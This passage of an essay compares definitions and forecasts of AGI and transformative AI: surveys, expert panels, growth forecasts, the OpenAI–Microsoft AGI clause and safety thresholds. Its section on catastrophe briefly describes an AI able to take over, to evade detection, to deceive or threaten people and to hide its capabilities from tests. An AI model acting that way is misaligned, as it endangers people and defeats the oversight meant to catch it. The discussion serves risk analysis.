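Here 0.01 is the chance that the world was on course anyway, found by multiplying the probabilities of the first five conditions. The chance that none of the five delays then occurred is 0.38. The answer is more than 30 times the original estimate.

Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers. But almost the whole 14% comes from the 5% figures, which were only suggestions. With 1% for each event, the result is about 3%. The critic also pointed out that, if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right about the first five conditions, most futures would miss the deadline by decades, so a boom or a race would have to make up a great deal of time. The recalculation is therefore a weak forecast, but it shows that even small chances of events the list left out would raise the estimate well above 0.4%.

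### How much the definition contributed

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly attributed their low figure to the strictness of the contest's definition. One can test this by deleting the conditions about running costs, robots and mass production, which would be unnecessary if AI had to be as capable as people but could be expensive, rare and without a body. The probabilities of the remaining seven conditions multiply to 9%.

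| | Contest's definition | Without conditions on cost, robots and mass production |
|---|---|---|
| Original ten-step method | 0.4% | 9% |
| With three events that could speed AI up, at 5% each | About 14% | About 20% |

These figures are rough, because removing a condition should change the probabilities that depended on it. Even so, the effect of the definition clearly depends on the method. Loosening the definition multiplies the original estimate by more than 20 but raises the revised estimate by less than 50%.

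Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also disagreed with the contest's judges, even though they used the judges' definition. The judges' own estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, at least 25 times Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4%. Some of that difference may come from the paper's reading of the definition, which required AI to be in use at scale and not merely possible. The rest must come from the paper's method and from different beliefs about AI.

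### The conditions in 2026

Nobody can score the five conditions about delay until the deadline, which is still 16 years away, but some of the other conditions already look different. In 2023, Sanders thought it clear that the algorithms and data for AGI did not exist, and gave a 60% chance that people would find suitable algorithms by 2043. Three years later, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues report a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at most a 30% chance of solving any Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sanders's 60% now looks low for intellectual work, but it also covered physical skills, where the evidence is much weaker.

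The Remote Labor Index allows a rough check on running costs. Its limit was $150 per project, so running Claude Fable 5 on all 240 projects could cost at most $36,000. The same work took people over 6,000 hours, so the AI cost at most $6 per hour of human work. It succeeded on only 15.8% of projects, which means each hour's worth of acceptable work cost up to about $38, excluding the cost of checking it. A success rate of 24% would have brought this below the paper's price of $25. For this kind of work, AI is now much closer to meeting that price than to meeting the paper's standard of competence.

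The argument that AI would be slow to learn some skills has held up better. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that an AI can play millions of games of chess or Go in a few hours because a computer can run and score each game, while a self-driving car has to learn on real roads. AI's rapid progress in coding and mathematics since then fits this argument. Cheap robots that can do most manual work don't exist yet.

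Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many people's forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts' forecasts were more accurate but still too slow. Todd's own were also too slow. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. These results are a good reason to distrust low estimates of AI's capabilities, but they are weak evidence about how much economies will grow as a result.

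### Two questions with almost the same meaning

Even a change of wording that should make no difference can move a forecast by decades. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. AI Impacts has since run a 2024 survey, but its survey *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon".

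Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", while others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what businesses would adopt, and excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

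In every edition of the survey, the forecast date for machines that can do every occupation has been more than 60 years later than the date for machines that can do every task. It should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap in years |
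|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers it wrote to took part, and they may not be typical, but that would affect both groups equally and could not produce a gap between their forecasts. Each person saw only one of the questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce the gap.

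Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which might have led respondents to give earlier dates. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents who got the question about occupations had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem further away.

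The word "task" may also have misled respondents. According to a post on the online forum LessWrong, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Grace originally meant the word to be broad enough to include whole occupations. Respondents who pictured smaller tasks, such as translating a page or summarising a report, were answering an easier question. Others may have missed the instruction to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues made that mistake when they wrote that the survey's question about occupations requires economic deployment.

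The researchers gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037, a much smaller gap of ten years. The 2116 date also depends partly on the statistical method. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers. For these respondents, any estimate for 93 years ahead is extrapolated from the curve.

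Forecasts also depended heavily on whether people were asked for dates or probabilities. Among those answering the question about tasks, people asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% put that year 17 years away. People asked for the probability in fixed years gave answers that put the 50% point 34 years away. Both groups had the same definition, but their forecasts differed by more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

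### What recent forecasts measure

Forecasts have changed considerably over the past decade. In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of around 2050 for AI that would meet her growth threshold. Sarma and colleagues report that later updates moved her estimates earlier by allowing for faster progress in algorithms and computing. They also report that others using newer data in such models get dates around 2030.

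On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and see how accurate they were, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus needs a test that somebody can mark as passed or failed, so its questions define AGI by a list of specific achievements. Sarma and colleagues consider this a lower standard than many definitions of AGI and think it probably makes its forecasts earlier than those from surveys.

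Two of Google DeepMind's founders expect AGI sooner still. Legg puts the chance of his minimal AGI arriving before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI could arrive by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, Kanchwala writes. The two forecasts are consistent, since Legg's definition should be easier to meet.

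In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its large panel of AI experts and superforecasters about an AI that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each. The AI would count even if running it cost up to five times as much as paying people. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that it would not, the date by which it becomes more likely than not is about 2057.

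| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2016 | A transition as large as the industrial revolution | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Software that could raise world growth tenfold | Median around 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | 2023 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
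| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AI that passes a list of specific tests | Median about 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals at most desk work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | The kinds of cognitive tasks people typically do | 65% before 2028 |

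Different definitions explain some of this spread. The panel's AI has to beat very good professionals in every office job, while Legg's only has to do what ordinary people can. But Hassabis's definition is also demanding, and his date is about two decades earlier than the panel's, so he must expect faster progress. He may be biased because he runs a company trying to build AGI, though Todd's comparison suggests that company leaders' forecasts have recently been better than most.

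The panel's forecasts may also have been too cautious. Its members predicted the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported just over three hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### The same experts on parity and impact

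The panel also answered a question about impact, so we can compare the same people's forecasts under two kinds of definition. The question used the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

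On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10. The figures for levels 9 and 10 add up to a 35% chance that AI would have at least as much impact as agriculture. The experts also gave an 80% chance that AI able to outperform professionals would arrive this century and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Together, these forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of such AI by 2039.

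So the experts considered an impact on the scale of agriculture more likely by about 2040 than AI that was better than most professionals at desk work. This fits the view that uneven AI can transform society. The comparison is not exact, because the figures for impact are averages, which a few very confident people can raise, while those for professional work come from medians. The question about professional work also required most of the panel to agree that the AI existed, and agreement might come late.

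### Economists who expect modest growth

A measure based on economic growth gives almost the opposite result. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the study whose low growth forecasts puzzled Cunningham, reports a survey that the institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. The participants included 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

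They considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI could do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it could do almost all of those that take five days. With rapid progress, AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, do years of research in months or days, and control robots able to help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, so the rapid scenario comes close to meeting many parity definitions.

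The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and moderate progress a 47% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study. Yet their median forecast for US output growth was 2.5% a year, compared with 1.7–2.0% in typical official and private forecasts. Even if progress was rapid, they expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050. That would be high for a rich country, but the United States grew that fast over the 1990s.

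The economists' 80% range for this figure was wide, from 1% to 7%. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two ends, they saw about a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7% after rapid progress. An economist with these views would put the chance of something near parity by 2030 at 14%, and the chance of both that and growth above 7% at roughly 1.4% (14% times one in ten). Growth at Cotra's threshold of 20–30% would be less likely still. The calculation omits futures in which rapid progress comes after 2030, so the total chance of such growth is somewhat higher.

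The economists' explanations included the bottlenecks people create when AI can do only some of the work, and the decades earlier technologies took to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of chips and electricity, an ageing population, trade wars, and the lack of precedent for double-digit growth in a developed economy. A few raised the possibility of war or social collapse.

Bottlenecks alone would not keep growth as low as 3.5%. Growing at that rate instead of 1.7% for 25 years would make the economy about 55% larger. In the simple model of bottlenecks, where no task can replace another, AI would produce that gain by making about 35% of tasks free. The economists also expected fewer people to be working or looking for work, which raises the share to about 43%. But AI in the rapid scenario can do *most* tasks by 2030. The scenario specifies only that AI will cost no more than people,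 not that it will be free, but its cost would have another 20 years to fall. The economists must therefore also expect businesses to leave much of what AI can do unused, or other problems to cancel the gains.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert on its regular panel gave only a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. Some of the economists who forecast the highest growth doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure in such a different world.

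Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variation in the experts' long-run forecasts into disagreement about when very capable AI would arrive and disagreement about what it would do to the economy. Most of the variation came from disagreement about the economic effects. Knowing when someone expects AGI is therefore a poor guide to when, or whether, they expect an economic transformation.

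## The purpose a definition serves

Beliefs about AI's abilities are a poor guide to its expected economic effects, so no single date can serve everyone who has to plan for AI. A finance ministry needs to know when wages will change, while a company guarding against a dangerous model has to act before anyone uses it. Whether a definition of transformative AI is sensible depends on what someone plans to do when AI meets it.

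### Preparing for catastrophe

Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest asked about AI that could do nearly all valuable work, although the organisers' real concern was existential risk. A critic commenting online on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's entry thought people should watch for a much lower bar, closer to the ability to take over. An AI has that ability if it could seize control from people and keep it, whether or not it ever tries.

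Such an AI might lack most human skills and need to excel at only a few, such as breaking into computers and avoiding detection. It would not need to do physical work itself if it could get people to do it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. METR lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control among the possible dangers of AGI, and notes that weaker systems could pose each of them to a lesser degree.

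Takeover ability also depends on the world around the AI. A model that could take over a country with poor computer security might fail in one with good security. Better defences can therefore delay when AI could take over, but they would not change when it matched a nurse or a translator.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that economic growth is an overrated way to judge when powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will then advance. He cites Cotra's definition, a tenfold acceleration in growth, as an example of this practice, which had become standard. He cares most about the point of no return, after which people can do little to prevent a disaster, and he expects it to come before growth in world output accelerates.

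His argument is plausible because AI raises GDP only when people use it to produce things, and raises it noticeably only when many people do. Suppose a company finishes training a dangerous model in January and releases it in July, and businesses then take two years to reorganise around it. Growth statistics would not show the effect until two and a half years after training ended, but the model could do harm as soon as it was trained.

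Kokotajlo also objects to Christiano's measure of AI takeoff speed, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so people would see extraordinary growth before the fastest change arrived. That would be a useful warning if AI became able to take over only after the four-year doubling. If it could do so earlier, the takeoff might never reach the growth that Christiano's measure describes.

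In a reply to a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, because growth should accelerate there first, but he thought most of his points still applied. National figures would show the acceleration sooner, but little sign of a model that its developer had not released.

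The main advantage of economic impact is that it is observable and hard to fake. Nobody can safely test whether an AI can take over the world, so evaluators test parts of that ability, such as hacking, and guess how they would combine. Developers can also train a model to do well on known tests, and a model might hide what it can do, since METR cites early signs of deception and scheming in AI systems. Faking a large rise in world output would require businesses worldwide to report sales of things they had not made. Nadella preferred growth to companies' announcements of AGI for a similar reason.

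This makes rapid growth good evidence that AI is powerful, but slow growth isn't good evidence that AI is safe. For someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, an unreliable test before release is more useful than a reliable statistic after it. If delaying a release costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of that disaster exceeds one in 1,000. At such odds, tests of dangerous abilities can justify a delay long before they prove that an AI could take over.

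### Economic policy

Wages, jobs and tax revenue depend on what employers do with AI, so economic policy needs a measure of realised impact. According to METR, whether AGI depresses wages or causes mass unemployment depends on how quickly businesses adopt it, how fast its abilities advance and how far regulation prevents automation. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI scenarios, likewise warns against treating the date when transformative AI is developed as the date when it transforms society.

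AI could match human experts in every domain without changing the labour market. If AI could do everything a pharmacist does but the law still required a pharmacist in every shop, pharmacists would keep their jobs. The labour market could also change before AI matches experts in every domain. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, AI does no physical work, yet unemployment rises sharply and labour's share of income falls by a quarter.

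To see what that scenario could do to a government's budget, suppose the government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%, and has no other taxes.

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 132 |
| Wages | 60 | 59.4 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 72.6 |
| Tax revenue | 24 | 28.7 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 21.8% |

The government collects about 20% more money, but its revenue grows more slowly than the economy because capital income, which is taxed at a lower rate than wages, grows fastest. It also has more unemployed people to support and must pay more for builders, whose work AI does not do. With equal tax rates on wages and capital, revenue would have kept pace with output. To foresee any of this, a finance ministry needs to know how AI will divide income between workers and owners, which neither a parity definition nor a growth threshold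 specifies.

Governments often don't need to know whether AI caused a change. A translator who loses her job needs an income whether the cause was AI or a recession, so a government could pay extra benefits whenever unemployment passed a set level. The cause matters more if the government wants to retrain her, because it would be a waste to teach her another job that AI is about to take over.

Defining transformative AI by its realised impact leaves governments little time to prepare. Changing a tax system can take years, so they also need forecasts of what AI could do if businesses adopted it. Convergence Analysis thinks the gap between development and transformation could be short, and that "adoption" may be the wrong way to think about AI agents that can acquire resources for themselves. The pace of transformation might then depend on the agents' abilities and goals as well as on employers'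 decisions.

### When AGI was a contract term

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to attach legal consequences to AGI. In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power, and it announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft rather than shift its focus to building a product. Their contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter uses almost the same wording but refers to "systems", which makes it easier to count several specialised systems together.

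Under the original agreement, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI developed AGI, and OpenAI's board could declare that it had. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* explains that the clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of the new abilities, but also gave OpenAI a possible way out of the contract and leverage in negotiations. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

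OpenAI could benefit from its power to make a declaration without using it. Suppose Microsoft valued its access at $50 billion and saw a 10% chance of losing it to a premature declaration. It would have given up as much as $5 billion in other terms to remove the risk. The definition's vagueness increased this leverage, because the contract did not specify how to measure "most" work and Microsoft could not be sure of winning a dispute.

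A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test. According to documents described by The Information, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026) quotes the documents in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this test as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people at most valuable work.

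The number came from what OpenAI could owe its investors, so it is a poor measure of an AI's capability. It protected Microsoft because OpenAI's technology would not count as AGI until it could pay those investors in full. An AI that did most of the world's work could fail the test if competition drove prices down to costs, while a much weaker AI with a large advertising business could satisfy the financial part. The test would also have been hard to verify, because it reportedly concerned the *ability* to earn $100 billion, and accounts only show what a company has already earned. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the two companies could have spent years arguing about what its systems might earn later.

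In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. The panel's decision therefore mattered much less than the board's once had.

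The panel of independent experts would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could have stopped OpenAI from declaring too early but not too late. This was reasonable, since OpenAI stood to save money by declaring early. The announcement did not say who would be on the panel or what evidence they would use, and the experts could have disagreed about the definition as much as everyone else does.

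The same agreement set a more precise threshold. It would limit the computing power of Microsoft's models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. Engineers can measure the computing that goes into a model without agreeing on what the model can do, so such a limit is easy to enforce. But it becomes less informative as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing.

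In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and the process for judging it had not changed. The terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April appear to drop both. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

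When Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" that September, it therefore had no apparent effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI could have led to the end of the payments. Dates and a sum of money make each side's obligations much clearer than AGI did. But they don't help keep very powerful AI out of commercial hands, which was the original aim, because Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 however powerful the models become.

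### Safety commitments

A company may also be slow to recognise that its AI has met a threshold, because the safety commitments that then take effect usually cost money. For Anthropic's threshold on the pace of AI research, METR's estimates fell on both sides of the required doubling, depending on the method, so anyone who wanted a particular answer could find a defensible calculation to support it.

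Having an outside organisation make the estimate reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it if the company controls what the public can see, as Anthropic did when it redacted key evidence from METR's report. A commitment is stronger if the company chooses the method and the judge before anyone knows the result, and says what it will do if the evidence is unclear. For example, it could promise to act when the upper end of the estimate reaches two. It would then sometimes act too soon, but it could not use uncertainty as a reason to wait.

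### Questions that forecasters can settle

A forecasting question needs an answer by a stated date, and people who disagree about AI should be able to agree on that answer from public evidence. Otherwise nobody can tell which forecasters were right. Many definitions that make sense in an argument do badly by this standard.

| Definition | What could settle the question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
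| AI better than people at every task | One task that AI cannot do shows it is unmet | No complete list of tasks exists to show it is met |
| AI better than 90% of professionals at most desk work | The agreement of most of an expert panel | Experts may agree late or interpret the evidence differently |
| A fixed list of tests, as on Metaculus | Published results | AI may pass without being useful at much else |
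| World growth of 10% | National accounts | Figures arrive late, and statisticians revise them |
| World growth of 20–30% if people used AI wherever it was profitable | Nothing directly observable | Economists would have to estimate the effect of use that has not happened |
| A change as large as the industrial revolution | Historians' judgement | It could take many decades |
| Ability to take over | A takeover | Any earlier evidence is indirect |

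Growth thresholds work best when they are based on actual output, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. If forecasters also want to know whether AI caused the growth, they again need someone to judge that.

Even an exact test can leave room for dispute. Suppose someone had asked in August 2026 whether any model would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September. GPT-6 Astra passed that mark with one set-up and fell well short of it with the other, so the answer would depend on which set-up counted. Specifying the set-up would settle this, but each added detail takes the question further from what most people want to know. Few people care about a score on unfamiliar games except as evidence of something broader.

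Public evidence also excludes much of what happens inside AI companies. If a question asks about the most capable model in existence, forecasters may not be able to learn the answer for months. Asking only about released models makes the question answerable, but less useful to someone worried about a catastrophe. An expert panel is a compromise, since its members can weigh incomplete evidence but not evidence that companies keep secret.

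Kokotajlo warns against the opposite mistake of forecasting AI from economic data alone. David Roodman's model of long-run growth projects that world output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Kokotajlo calculated that this would imply a median date of 2037 for transformative AI, but he thought Roodman would probably agree that nobody should use the model that way. Forecasters can easily check growth, but that doesn't make past growth a good predictor of AI.

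### Several thresholds instead of one

Because these uses place conflicting demands on a definition, one could measure several thresholds separately instead of looking for a single one. Sarma and colleagues partly do this by distinguishing whether a capability exists from whether it is deployed and how it affects society. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI similarly allow people to rate a system's ability without deciding whether it is "really" AGI.

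Convergence Analysis shows how much people can disagree about where to set a single threshold. Google DeepMind researchers suggest that rapid social change might follow from "competent" AGI, which is at least as good as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Ben Garfinkel, who compared AI with earlier revolutionary technologies, proposes near-complete automation as the benchmark. Survey researchers often ask when AI will match people at between 80% and 100% of tasks. Convergence Analysis uses AI that automates "a large fraction of current tasks" as its own threshold. AI could reach these thresholds decades apart, although people use all of them to mark roughly the same transformation.

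Separate measurements would be more informative about 2026 than any of these thresholds. Someone worried about runaway AI research should watch the pace of research at companies such as Anthropic, where it seems to have sped up sharply. A labour minister should watch productivity and employment, which show little sign of a transformation so far. Averaging these measurements into one score would hide what each person needs to know.

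Using several thresholds is less clear than using one. A single rough term was enough for Karnofsky to decide whether AI deserved a funder's attention, and voters and ministers can remember one date more easily than four. With several thresholds, a company can also advertise whichever it has passed and ignore the others, just as Huang could choose any definition of AGI that suited him.

Using several thresholds to trigger the same action also creates a problem. Suppose a government would declare an emergency if AI met any one of four thresholds, and each had a 5% chance of giving a false alarm in a given year. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If the government instead waited until AI met all four, and each had a 90% chance of detecting a real emergency, it would act in only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of real emergencies.

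Giving each threshold its own response avoids most of this problem. A developer could delay releasing a model that passed a test of biological weapons skills, and a government could extend benefits if unemployment rose. Neither would have to wait for the other, or for agreement that transformative AI had arrived. People would still have to maintain each measure and explain it to the public, which is harder than announcing a single date.
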